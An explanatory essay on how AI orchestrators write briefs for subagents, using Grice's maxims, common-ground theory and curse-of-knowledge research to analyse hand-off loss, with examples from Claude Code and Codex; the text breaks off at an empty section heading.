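# How well AI orchestrators judge what their subagents know when they brief them

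## What an orchestrator knows and what its subagent sees

An AI orchestrator is an instance of a language model that divides a task into parts and assigns some of them to other instances, its subagents. Coding assistants and research tools commonly have one instance that talks to the user and keeps the plan, while others search files, run tests or read sources. The orchestrator assigns work to each subagent in a written brief, which contains instructions and background. In many systems the subagent learns little about the task from anywhere else, so its work depends a good deal on how well the orchestrator judges what the subagent already knows and what it still needs.

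A model instance gets general knowledge, such as how websites keep a user logged in, from its training. The details of a particular job must be in its context, which is all the text it can see when it produces its next output. Two instances of the same model share their training but can have entirely different contexts, so an orchestrator may be briefing an exact copy of itself that has no prior information about the job.

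### The delegation cycle

By the time an orchestrator delegates, its context usually holds the user's request and conditions, the files it has opened, the commands it has run, the error messages it has read and the explanations it has rejected. To delegate, it calls a tool, a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, and writes the brief into that call. The tool is named Agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and spawn_agent in OpenAI's multi-agent interface. The software then opens a separate context for a new instance, which searches, edits and runs commands until it finishes or stalls.

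The subagent returns a report, usually just its last message. In *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long contexts, the orchestrator likewise adds only the subagent's final answer to its context and doesn't see the intermediate tool calls. An orchestrator that sees only the result may never find out that a poor brief led the subagent to try a fruitless approach first.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, says the main conversation is where the user and the model define requirements, constraints and decisions, and warns that this conversation can become less reliable as logs and exploration notes pile up. To avoid this, subagents do the noisy work elsewhere and return summaries. But the requirements, constraints and decisions then remain in a conversation that the subagent may not be able to see.

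### Fresh start and fork

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent that starts fresh sees neither the orchestrator's conversation history nor the files the orchestrator has already read. It starts with standing instructions for its type, the brief, a snapshot of the state of the code repository, and the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which developers keep rules and notes for the model. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, skip the snapshot and the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money. An orchestrator therefore has to consider which type it is calling before it relies on the subagent having a project rule, and Anthropic advises restating in the brief any rule that must reach the subagent.

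In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to put file paths, error messages and decisions in the brief, because the brief is the only channel from the orchestrator to a fresh subagent. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that turned a theorem of quantum physics into a computer-checked proof. The subagents could not see the orchestrator's conversation and acted only on the instructions, notes and files they received. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, also require every subagent prompt to be self-contained.

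A fork is a subagent that inherits the orchestrator's conversation instead of starting fresh. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows that Codex takes a snapshot of the orchestrator's history, creates the fork from it, and lets the fork run independently. Anything the orchestrator learns after the snapshot reaches the fork only if someone sends it on.

Not every subagent starts fresh. OpenAI's fork_turns setting lets the orchestrator decide how much of its context to pass on, and OpenAI's sample call sets it to "all". In the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user who had Codex examine its own source code reported that the newer multi-agent mode passes on the full retained history by default, after filtering out some material such as reasoning and traces of tool calls. This is weaker evidence than documentation, but if it is right, even a "full" fork can lack a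 conclusion that the orchestrator reached in its reasoning and never wrote into the conversation. Claude Code also lets the model start forks on its own by default. An orchestrator may therefore be choosing its reader as well as its words, and a one-line brief that is clear to a fork can be useless to a subagent that starts fresh.

### "Fix the log-out bug"

Suppose a user complains that a website logs people out at random. An orchestrator investigates for an hour and rules out the cookie code, which stores a token in the browser to keep someone logged in. It also finds the command that runs the tests. The user has told it not to change the public interface, the functions that other programs rely on. The orchestrator then starts a fresh subagent with the brief "Fix the log-out bug."

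The phrase has only one possible meaning to the orchestrator, but a newcomer could just as easily take it to mean that the log-out button does not work. The subagent can find some of the information it lacks by reading the code and running commands, though the effort this takes varies widely.

| What the brief omits | Can the subagent find it out? | Likely cost of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose their sessions at random | Perhaps, if a file or a recent code change mentions the complaint | It repairs the wrong thing |
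| The cookie code is not the cause | Yes, by repeating the investigation | Lost time, or a needless change to working code |
| The public interface must not change | Only if someone wrote the rule down in the project | A fix that passes the tests and breaks other programs |
| The test command | Usually, from the project's configuration files | A short delay |

Leaving the test command out of the brief hardly matters, because shared files can fill such gaps. OpenAI, for example, has the orchestrator and its subagents work in the same filesystem when a job needs one. Leaving out the ban on changing the interface matters more. A subagent can see the interface in the code, but it can't tell from the code that the user wants the interface left alone, and without being told of the ban it has no particular reason to look for one.

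A subagent can't easily ask for information it lacks. Claude Code doesn't give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions. In some configurations a subagent can message the orchestrator, but it would first have to notice that something was missing.

Lu and colleagues' project provides an example similar to the ruled-out cookie code. Their agents kept shared notes of what they had tried and what had failed, because without the notes each dead end "would be re-investigated from scratch". When the orchestrator delegated a proof, it could attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples.

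A usable brief for the log-out case can be short: "Find out why users lose their sessions at random, and fix it. I have ruled out the cookie code. Do not change the public interface. Run the tests with make test."

### The vocabulary of the problem

Psychologists and linguists who study conversation distinguish common ground from privileged information, and the distinction helps describe what went wrong in the shorter version. Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. Here it includes general programming knowledge, and also the code if the orchestrator knows that the subagent can open it. Privileged information is what the writer knows and the reader does not, such as the result of the cookie investigation.

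Audience design means fitting a message to what its reader knows and needs. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate how much of one's own knowledge others share or can infer. It would explain why "the log-out bug" might seem a sufficient description to an orchestrator that has spent an hour on that bug. A brief with little detail does not prove that an orchestrator has this tendency, since the orchestrator could also have written carelessly or expected the subagent to investigate.

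An orchestrator under-informs its subagent when it leaves out something the subagent needs and cannot recover, and over-informs it when it includes something the subagent does not need or should not have. Pasting in the whole record of the cookie investigation would be over-informing. It would be worse to state a hunch as fact, for example by writing "the fault is in the token renewal" when the orchestrator only suspected the code that renews login tokens. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, a framework for personal AI agents, describe the same trade-off for any material that software places in a context. If there is too little, the agent has to reconstruct the background, and if there is too much, irrelevant text dilutes its attention. They also point out that orchestrators brief subagents in ordinary prose. No typed form rejects a brief with a missing condition, so a correct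 specification depends on the orchestrator's wording.

### Four ways for delegation to fail

When the log-out repair goes wrong, the brief is only one possible cause. Zhu and colleagues separate failures in how the orchestrator divided the task, in the hand-off, and in the subagent's own work. The orchestrator may also have lacked the necessary fact itself.

**The orchestrator never had the fact.** Perhaps the log-outs happen only when the clocks of two servers drift apart, and nobody has shown the orchestrator the server logs, so it could not have put this in the brief. In a real case, Lu and colleagues' earliest attempt relied on a single review article, which did not contain enough for the full proof. After they supplied the primary papers, the system worked out a new strategy.

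An orchestrator can also lose facts before it writes the brief. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces older exchanges with a summary, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this summary can silently drop a constraint the user stated early. What the orchestrator knows about the conversation therefore depends on what its context contains when it writes the brief.

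**The orchestrator had the fact and did not pass it on.** This is hand-off loss, and it happened twice in the log-out brief, which left out both the cookie result and the ban on changing the interface.

**The orchestrator passed the fact on and the subagent misused it.** For example, the brief forbids changes to the public interface, but the subagent renames a public function anyway. If the orchestrator had softened the ban to "try to keep the interface stable", the brief would be partly to blame, because it would not have told the subagent that changes were forbidden.

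**The orchestrator divided the task badly.** For example, one subagent gets the login page and another gets the session store, but the fault lies in how the two interact. Rewording the briefs would not fix this. OpenAI recommends keeping dependent steps with the main agent for this kind of reason, and Anthropic gives similar advice about phases that share a lot of context, such as planning, implementation and testing.

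Of these four causes, only hand-off loss is a failure of audience design. Unneeded and unfounded additions to the brief are the same kind of failure, since they also come from misjudging what the reader should get. The other three causes can produce the same broken website, so a failed run alone is weak evidence of how well an orchestrator understands its subagents.

To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs the orchestrator's context at the time it wrote the brief, everything the subagent received, and a record of what the subagent then did. A failure counts as hand-off loss only if the missing fact was in the orchestrator's context, was absent from the subagent's starting material, and was something the subagent needed and could not reasonably recover. Zhu and colleagues note that establishing this means reconstructing the whole trace afterward, which is rarely straightforward. Access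 to these records also varies. Claude Code saves subagent transcripts as files on the user's machine, while OpenAI's multi-agent interface, still in beta, encrypts messages between agents, and its sample output shows the brief only as an encrypted string.

The categories are even harder to tell apart in longer chains. By default, Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. If the top orchestrator omits the ban on changing the interface, that is hand-off loss. When the subagent then briefs a helper, it has done nothing wrong, judged on that brief alone, because it omits the ban only for lack of having received it.

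Anthropic's 2025 account of its own research system gives an early example of how hard the sorting can be. In that system, a lead model sends out several subagents to search in parallel. At first the lead model wrote short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and subagents duplicated one another's work. The account is a developer's recollection about its own product, so it shows that the problem occurred but not how often.

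The subagents' duplicated searches could have either of two causes, and would look the same in both cases. The lead model may have planned a sensible division, such as one period or one industry for each subagent, but failed to write it down, which would be hand-off loss. Or it may never have worked out a division, which would be a planning failure.

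## How much a brief should say: Grice's maxim of quantity and common ground

The same brief can say enough for one reader and too little for another, so a word count can't settle whether it is too short or too long. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) offers a better standard from the philosophy of language. It treats conversation as a cooperative activity whose participants recognize some common purpose and expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. Grice called this the cooperative principle.

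Under Grice's maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Grice gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. An orchestrator breaks the maxim when it tells its subagent too little or too much.

Grice was less sure of the second half of the maxim, which is to say no more than is required. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, and that the maxim "Be relevant" might already cover the problem. But he also saw that extra information could do harm, because it can raise side issues and listeners may assume it is there for a reason. A subagent that finds forty lines about cookies in its brief could sensibly conclude that the cookie code still matters.

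Grice's maxims can also conflict. If the orchestrator suspects the code that renews login tokens, the first half of the quantity maxim favors mentioning it, but the quality maxim rules out claims without adequate evidence. The orchestrator can satisfy both by writing, "I suspect the token renewal code but have not tested it."

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, turned the maxims into a formula for teams of language models whose members hold different private information. They compare what a message conveys with the gap between what the speaker knows and what everyone can already see:

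recoverability = (statements in the message that the speaker's information supports) ÷ (statements in the message, in the gap, or in both)

Suppose the gap in the log-out case consists of three facts: the random loss of sessions, the cookie result and the interface ban. A brief that conveys two of them scores 2/3, and one that conveys all three but adds two unfounded guesses about the cause scores 3/5. Repeating a true fact that the subagent can already see adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so a perfect score stays perfect. The formula therefore penalizes omissions and misleading additions but not harmless-looking padding, which is the case Grice was unsure about.

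The same researchers also tested message length. Three models each saw one side of a Lego structure and instructed a fourth, the builder. When a small open model gave the instructions, a GPT-4.1-mini builder tended to make more failed moves when the messages were longer. A GPT-5.4-mini builder did about equally well with long and short messages. Length is a rough measure of excess, since some messages may have been long because the position was hard to describe. Still, the result suggests that the right amount to say depends on how capable the reader is.

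### What the writer takes for granted

What a message needs to contain also depends on what its reader already knows. Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts from a simple model in which the common ground of a conversation is its participants' common belief. Something is common belief if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief, and she can be wrong. An orchestrator that writes "the log-out bug" presupposes that the subagent can tell which bug that is.

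When a speaker wrongly presupposes that a listener knows something, the listener can often infer it. If Alice says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob, who had never heard of a sister, infers that she has one. Philosophers call this accommodation, and it is enough for Bob because he doesn't need to know which sister Alice means. A subagent asked to fix "the log-out bug" can also infer that there is one, but it still doesn't know what to repair.

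Two readers can also have the same information without it being common ground between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes to them jointly, her visit becomes common ground. An orchestrator that forbids interface changes in two separate briefs creates the same situation as Betty's separate e-mails. Each subagent can obey the ban, but neither can count on the other to do so unless the orchestrator tells it that the other has the same instruction.

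### How people judge what they share

The "and so on" in the definition of common belief creates a puzzle, which *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) illustrates with an example. Ann and Bob both read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. Ann then sees a correction in the late edition, which names *Monkey Business*, and asks Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". If Bob missed the correction, he will think of the wrong film.

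Even if Ann knows that Bob saw the correction, he will assume that she still means the old film unless he realizes that she saw it too. Clark and Marshall extended the example to show that each new layer of "Ann knows that Bob knows" can leave room for another misunderstanding. Checking infinitely many layers would take forever, yet people produce phrases like Ann's in seconds.

People could check only the first few layers, but Clark and Marshall doubted that they normally do even that. They wrote that anything beyond the fourth "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". Theorists still disagree about whether common ground needs infinitely many layers. The dispute hardly matters for the log-out brief, because the trouble starts at the second layer. The orchestrator knows which bug it means but has no good reason to think that the subagent knows.

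Clark and Marshall proposed that people look for a single piece of evidence that justifies all the layers at once. If Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it, they can take the candle as mutually known. People can also use weaker evidence, but then they have to assume more about the other person. The evidence comes mainly from belonging to the same community, shared surroundings and shared conversation. An orchestrator can rely on some of these much more than others.

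**Community membership.** Two psychiatrists who have just met can assume that they both know Freud's theory of neurosis. Two instances of the same model have even stronger grounds for assuming shared knowledge, because they had the same training. Clark and Marshall distinguished generic knowledge, such as what dogs are like, from knowledge of particular things, such as the film dog Rin Tin Tin. Shared training supplies generic knowledge and some famous particulars, but not the particulars of the job. The assumption is also less safe if the subagent runs on a smaller model.

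A shared filesystem gives an orchestrator and its subagent less common ground than two people have when looking at the same candle, because the orchestrator may have read a file that the subagent never opens. Clark and Marshall allowed for things the listener hasn't noticed but can find, and they called the assumption that he can find them locatability. For example, "Pass me the salt" works even if the listener hasn't noticed the salt, because he can look for it. Including a file path in a brief makes this assumption safer, provided that nobody has changed the file since the orchestrator read it.

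Once someone has mentioned a candle in a conversation, both speakers can refer to "the candle", and even to "the wick", since they know that candles have wicks. An orchestrator briefing a fresh subagent can refer in this way only to things the brief has introduced, but with a fork it can also refer to things from the conversation the fork inherited.

People who talk together develop private shorthand. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, quoted a speaker who described a picture to a new partner as a black bird with spots of white, looking down to the right. The same speaker called it "the firecracker bird" when talking to a partner who already knew the picture by that nickname. An orchestrator that writes "the log-out bug" in a brief is using the same kind of shorthand, a name that took on its meaning during a conversation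 the subagent never saw.

### What a written brief removes

In live conversation, a speaker can recover from a poor guess about the listener because the listener's reaction usually exposes it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) used the term "grounding" for the process by which people work toward a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In their account, a speaker's contribution is complete only when the listener gives evidence of understanding.

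In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no, so the question took three turns to ask. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) noted that many utterances remain only partly understood until later exchanges correct or expand them.

Clark and Brennan identified three common signs of understanding: acknowledgments such as "uh huh", continued attention, and a next turn that fits what came before. An orchestrator that sees only a subagent's final message gets neither of the first two. The report is the next turn, but it arrives after the work is over, and it can mislead. If the subagent repaired a broken log-out button when the orchestrator meant a different bug, it may still report "I fixed the log-out bug". The orchestrator may then take the repetition of its own phrase as confirmation that the subagent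 understood.

Clark and Brennan also compared media by what they let people do. Face to face, people share a place, see and hear each other, receive words immediately, can respond while the other person is still speaking, and take turns in order. In their comparison, letters and e-mail allow none of these things, but they let readers go back over the text and writers revise it before sending.

These differences affect which efforts are worthwhile. A long pause in conversation is awkward, so people speak before they have found the best wording and let their partners help. Clark and Brennan argued that speakers try to minimize the work that both parties do together. They contrasted this with Grice's maxims, which they took to require utterances that need no repair. In a letter, a delay hardly matters, but a correction from the reader is a lot of trouble, so it makes sense to put more work into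 the wording.

The recipient of a one-shot brief can't write back with questions, as the recipient of a letter can. A four-word request might be enough at a colleague's desk, where the colleague can ask "Which bug?", but it is risky in a brief. The protocols agents commonly use to communicate don't solve this problem. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of these protocols, gives the example of an agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield". Current protocols deliver and parse the message correctly, but they have no built-in way to ask which Springfield.

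### When an extra phrase is worth its tokens

The rational speech act framework expresses Grice's trade-off in numbers. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, used it to study speakers whose listeners may see things that they themselves cannot. Applied to a brief, it has the writer choose the message *m* with the highest value of

U(*m*) = log₂ P(intended meaning | *m*, *K*) − cost(*m*)

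Here *K* is what the writer assumes the reader knows, and P is the probability that a reader with that knowledge will infer the intended meaning. The cost term represents the effort of producing the message. With base-2 logarithms, the first term is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

After an hour on the random log-outs, the orchestrator may have only one bug in mind. It then assumes that P is 1 for any wording, so the first term is 0 and the shortest brief always scores highest. But suppose that, to the subagent, "Fix the log-out bug" is equally likely to mean any of four bugs: the log-out button does nothing, the button leads to an error page, sessions end at random, or logging out on one device leaves another logged in. The subagent then has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly. Since log₂(1/4) is −2, the brief is 2 bits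 short.

The table compares four briefs at an arbitrary price of 0.05 bits per token, counting each word as one token.

| Brief | Chance that the subagent picks the right bug | Value if the orchestrator assumes one candidate | Value with four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the log-out bug" | 1/4 | −0.20 | −2.20 |
| "Fix the log-out bug in session handling" | 1/2 | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| "Fix the log-out bug: users lose their sessions at random" | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
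| The third brief, plus "The complaint came in on Tuesday" | 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With four candidates, the third brief is best. Its six extra words add a penalty of 0.30 bits but supply the 2 bits that were missing. The sentence about Tuesday adds the same penalty and rules out nothing, so both halves of the maxim of quantity follow from the same calculation. The orchestrator that picks the first brief also calculates correctly, but it uses the wrong *K*.

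A writer often can't be sure what the reader knows. Hawkins and colleagues had the speaker average over the possibilities, and contrasted this with an egocentric speaker who considers only what she can see. If the subagent faces all four candidates with probability *q* and otherwise already knows the right one, the short brief lacks an average of 2*q* bits that the subagent needs. The six extra words are worth including whenever 2*q* exceeds 0.30, which means *q* is above 15 percent. An orchestrator that is 80 percent sure its subagent knows which bug it means should therefore still spell it out.

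The calculation also shows why unusual requirements deserve space. If a subagent would put the chance that the public interface is off limits at 1 in 10, a brief that omits the ban leaves out about 3.3 bits of information. A request to keep the tests passing adds much less, because most programmers would expect it anyway.

The weak point of the example is the penalty it puts on each token. If a wrong repair wastes 20,000 tokens, a brief that fails three times in four wastes 15,000 on average, and six more words are negligible by comparison. By that measure, almost any addition that might help would be worth making, and briefs would grow without limit. The more serious problem with length is that it dilutes the reader's attention. A realistic penalty would have to include this dilution and would differ from one reader to another, as the Lego results suggest.

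### Where the theory fits badly

The formula treats the reader's knowledge as fixed when the message arrives, but a subagent can go and look things up. Clark and Marshall's idea of locatability partly allows for this. In their example, Ann tells Bob that the number of sisters she has is the fourth root of 81, and Bob can work it out. For facts the subagent can find itself, the writer should compare the effort of stating them with the effort of finding them. By that test, the cookie result belongs in the brief and the test command is optional. This comparison assumes that the subagent has a reason to look.

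Hawkins and colleagues describe communication as a division of labor, in which a speaker can say less if the listener does more to work out the speaker's point of view. When a subagent can't or doesn't ask questions, the orchestrator has to do more of that work in advance. Even VanderHoeven and colleagues' test was more forgiving than a one-shot brief, because their builder could request clarification and saw new instructions every turn. Letting subagents ask questions would change how much a brief needs to say, but that is a decision about the system's design rather than the brief's wording.

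The theory also doesn't account well for information that a reader should not receive. Suppose the orchestrator starts a second subagent to check the repair. Telling it that the first subagent was confident in the fix would be true, brief and arguably relevant, but could make the check less independent. The formula's only penalty for a true statement is for its length, so it would need a separate penalty for revealing information like this. Grice's own wording fits this case better because it ties the right amount of information to the purpose of the exchange, which here is an independent check.

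Grice also noted that speakers can openly decline to cooperate, for example by saying "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". If a brief leaves something out without saying so, the subagent can't tell whether the orchestrator withheld the information, forgot it or never had it. The orchestrator can explain the omission in a sentence: "I have left out the first agent's reasoning so that you can judge the code for yourself."

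## How people misjudge what their listeners know

A writer who overestimates what the reader knows will think even a very short brief is enough. Psychologists study this mistake by giving one participant information that another lacks, then asking the informed participant to predict the other's judgments, estimate how well the other understood, or describe something to the other. People tend to act as if the other person shared their knowledge. How often they do this varies a lot from task to task, and psychologists disagree about the cause.

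### Guessing what a less informed person thinks

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, named the bias and introduced a way to measure it. They had 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other participants later read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included and guessed the first group's average prediction. These participants earned money for guesses within 10 percent of that average, so they had a financial incentive to ignore the actual earnings.

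Camerer and colleagues expressed each guess as a mixture:

guess = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × the uninformed group's average prediction

A participant's *w* is 0 if they ignore the actual earnings and 1 if they assume that everybody knew them. If the first group predicted $1.00 on average and the company earned $2.00, a guess of $1.30 gives a *w* of 0.3. On average, participants who saw the actual earnings made guesses that leaned toward them. People who guessed the first group's average without seeing the actual earnings did not lean that way, so seeing the earnings caused the error.

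One of the reports suggests how this can happen. Diamond Shamrock, a chemical company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979. According to its report, an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. The company earned $3.66 in 1980. Someone who knows this will notice the sentence about the 30 cents, because it explains the rise, and may assume that other readers gave it the same weight. In the same way, an orchestrator that has traced a bug to its cause could overestimate how clearly an error message points to that cause.

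Feedback made no measurable difference to the bias. Camerer and colleagues told 13 participants the correct answer after every guess, and these participants were about as biased as 19 others who got no feedback, though groups this small could hide a modest benefit. Trading reduced the bias. Two groups of nine students bought and sold assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, and their estimates were about half as biased as those of people guessing alone. The less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, which may have pulled the others toward better estimates, a correction that someone writing alone doesn't get.

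*The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999) found a similar problem with practical skills. Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to do a complex task, which in one study was using a cell phone. Experts made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time most. Techniques meant to correct this did little for them, and people with intermediate skill may have predicted better. Hinds found the same pattern after training some participants more than others, which makes it less likely that some other difference between experts and novices explains the result.

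### Speakers who think they were clear

The best-known demonstration comes from Newton's unpublished 1990 Stanford dissertation. Newton had some participants choose a familiar song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm on a table while others tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognize half the songs, but the listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only the taps. The gap is so large partly because a rhythm alone carries very little information, so ordinary prose is unlikely to produce one anywhere near as large.

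Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) found a smaller gap with ordinary sentences. Speakers said ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" while trying to convey one meaning, then judged whether the listener had understood it. They thought they had succeeded 72 percent of the time, but the actual rate was 61 percent. Speakers failed to notice 46 percent of the misunderstandings, but wrongly thought they had been misunderstood in only 12 percent of the cases where the listener understood.

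Keysar and Henly also asked overhearers, who knew what the speaker meant but were not trying to convey it, to judge the listeners' understanding. The overhearers did not systematically overestimate it, so knowing the intended meaning doesn't fully explain the speakers' error. Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they picked the numbers themselves. Speakers still believed their intonation had conveyed their meaning even when the researchers had warned them about the ambiguity.

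Writers can't use intonation to signal sarcasm. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent each other serious and sarcastic statements, either by e-mail or as voice recordings. Senders expected recipients to tell which statements were sarcastic about equally well in both media, but e-mail readers did only slightly better than chance.

| Experiment | What the sender had to convey | Success the sender expected | Actual success |
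|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | A song, by tapping | 50% | 2.5% |
| Keysar and Henly | One meaning of an ambiguous sentence, aloud | 72% | 61% |
| Kruger and colleagues | Sarcasm or seriousness, by voice | about 78% | about 73% |
| Kruger and colleagues | Sarcasm or seriousness, by e-mail | about 78% | 56% |

Kruger and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the way senders "hear" their own words. In a later experiment, some senders read their messages aloud in the wrong tone, such as reading a sarcastic message as if it were sincere, before estimating how well readers would interpret them. These senders were less overconfident. The exercise made them notice another way to read the same words, which a general warning may not do.

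In *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied a task closer to briefing a subagent, in which hospital interns finishing a shift tell a colleague about their patients. The researchers interviewed both sides afterward. In 60 percent of cases, the most important piece of information about a patient had not got across, although the departing intern believed it had. Tasks got across 65 percent of the time, but background knowledge only 38 percent. The interns still rated the hand-offs highly. If the same pattern holds for briefs, a task such as "Run the tests with make test" should get across more reliably than background such as "I have ruled out the cookie code". However, the study covered interns at a single hospital, and the incoming intern may sometimes have heard a fact without considering it important.

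Knowing someone well can make the error larger. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) compared how people communicate with friends or spouses and with strangers. People expected those close to them to understand more, and overestimated how well they communicated with them. People may take less care with friends because they do share a great deal. An orchestrator briefing a copy of itself could make the same mistake because the two share training.

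Listeners also overestimate how much they understand. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overrated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when hearing Spanish than when hearing a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers made a similar mistake about that dialect, which is close to their own language. Partial understanding can feel like full understanding, so a reader's failure to object is weak evidence that a message was clear.

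### Private knowledge in descriptions

People's estimates of how well they are understood show what they believe about their messages. In other experiments, researchers examine the messages themselves for signs that the speaker relied on knowledge the listener lacks.

In Horton and Keysar's *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (1996), speakers described shapes to a listener who could not see everything they saw. The University of Edinburgh's guide to common ground gives the example of a big triangle and a small one. If both people can see both triangles, the speaker needs to say "the big triangle". If the small one is hidden from the listener, "the triangle" is enough, and "big" refers to a comparison the listener can't make. With no time pressure, speakers used such size words more often when the listener could see both shapes. This difference disappeared when they had to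 hurry.

In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, 2006), speakers again described an object that both people could see while a second one of a different size, visible only to the speaker, stood nearby. On half the trials, the researchers told speakers to conceal what the hidden object was. Speakers used more size words on those trials, even though a size word would give the hidden object away. Trying to keep it secret presumably kept it on their minds.

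The previous section described an orchestrator that wants a second subagent to check a repair without learning that the first was confident in it. If orchestrators behave like these speakers, telling one to hide the first subagent's confidence could make it more likely to hint at it. Writing the brief from material that never mentions that confidence would be safer.

Including a size word the listener doesn't need is a small case of over-informing. *Shifting ground* (Hochstein and Barner, 2014) tested something closer to under-informing, the choice between "the" and "a". Each participant picked one of several toy animals, watched it find and eat some toy food, and then had to introduce it to a listener. "The monkey" suits a listener who saw the story, but a newcomer needs "a monkey", because "the" presupposes that the listener knows which monkey the speaker means.

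Of the participants who spoke to someone who had been there, 86 percent said "the". Of those who spoke to a newcomer, 52 percent still said it. Hochstein and Barner then tried several ways to bring the figure down:

| What happened before the participant told the story to a newcomer | Share who said "the" |
|---|---|
| The experimenter said only that the newcomer had missed the story | 52% |
| The experimenter also stressed that the newcomer didn't know which animal it was | 40% |
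| The participant walked to a different room | 52% |
| The participant and the newcomer had earlier handled another toy of the same kind | 42% |
| The participant wrote a letter about the story to an absent friend | 21% |

The groups had only about 20 people each, so 40 and 52 percent are not significantly different statistically, but the drop after writing a letter was significant. In the letters, 17 percent of the same group wrote "the", which suggests that people writing to someone absent do better than people talking to someone in front of them. The error probably did little harm, because "The monkey ate the banana" is easy to follow without knowing the monkey, though nobody measured whether the newcomers were confused.

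### How much of this is egocentrism?

People often use unneeded words even when they have no private knowledge to reveal, so an unneeded word is poor evidence of egocentrism. In *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006), speakers gave instructions for moving objects, and both people could see everything. When there was only one apple, "Put the apple in the box" was enough, but almost a third of the time speakers added something like "on the towel" to say which apple they meant.

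Listeners rated the longer instructions no worse than the concise ones, though they did mark down instructions that were too vague. But their eye movements showed that the extra phrase briefly sent them looking in the wrong place. Saying too much can therefore hinder readers even when they don't complain, which bears on Grice's doubt about whether it does harm.

Because people over-describe this much, the number of extra words in a message shows little about what the writer thinks the reader knows. Over-description doesn't account for the results of Horton and Keysar or of Wardlow Lane and colleagues, though, because both teams compared the same kind of description under different conditions.

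There is also good evidence that speakers adapt to what their listeners know. In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, Isaacs and Clark (1987) had pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom did not, arrange pictures of the city's landmarks by talking about them. Partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost at once. Experts could just name a building to other experts, but gave novices more description, often with the name. Novices learned the names as they went along, and the descriptions got shorter.

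Keysar's *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) questioned what such successes prove. A speaker who uses a fact that both people know may be using it because it is shared or merely because she knows it herself, and the paper argued that experiments must separate the two. Isaacs and Clark's study partly meets this demand, because experts with the same knowledge used different wording for different partners. But the partners were talking to each other, and a novice who hesitates or asks "Which one is that?" tells the expert what to do next, so the expert need not have predicted anything.

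Other evidence depends less on immediate reactions. Hochstein and Barner cite a 1996 study by Brennan and Clark in which speakers who had settled on "the high heel" with one partner went back to "the shoe" with a new one. They also cite Heller and colleagues, whose speakers used an object's name alone with partners who knew it and added a description for those who did not. Even in Hochstein and Barner's own experiment, people said "the" much less often to a newcomer than to someone who had seen the story, which they would not have done if they had never considered the listener.

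The curse of knowledge may also be smaller than first reported. An earlier experiment asked adults where a girl would look for a violin that someone had moved while she was away. Participants who knew where it was now were less inclined to say that she would look where she had left it, at least when the new place was a plausible guess. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated this in seven experiments with large samples and found an effect in the same direction but less than half as large. The original study would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect that small.

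That replication tested one laboratory task, so it is not direct evidence about e-mail or hospital hand-offs. The finding that people overestimate their own clarity has held up better in Keysar's laboratory. Lau, Geipel and colleagues reported in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) that Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood them, even after learning that the Americans spoke no Chinese. On balance, people do consider their listeners, but too little, and how much they do so depends on the situation.

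### Rival explanations

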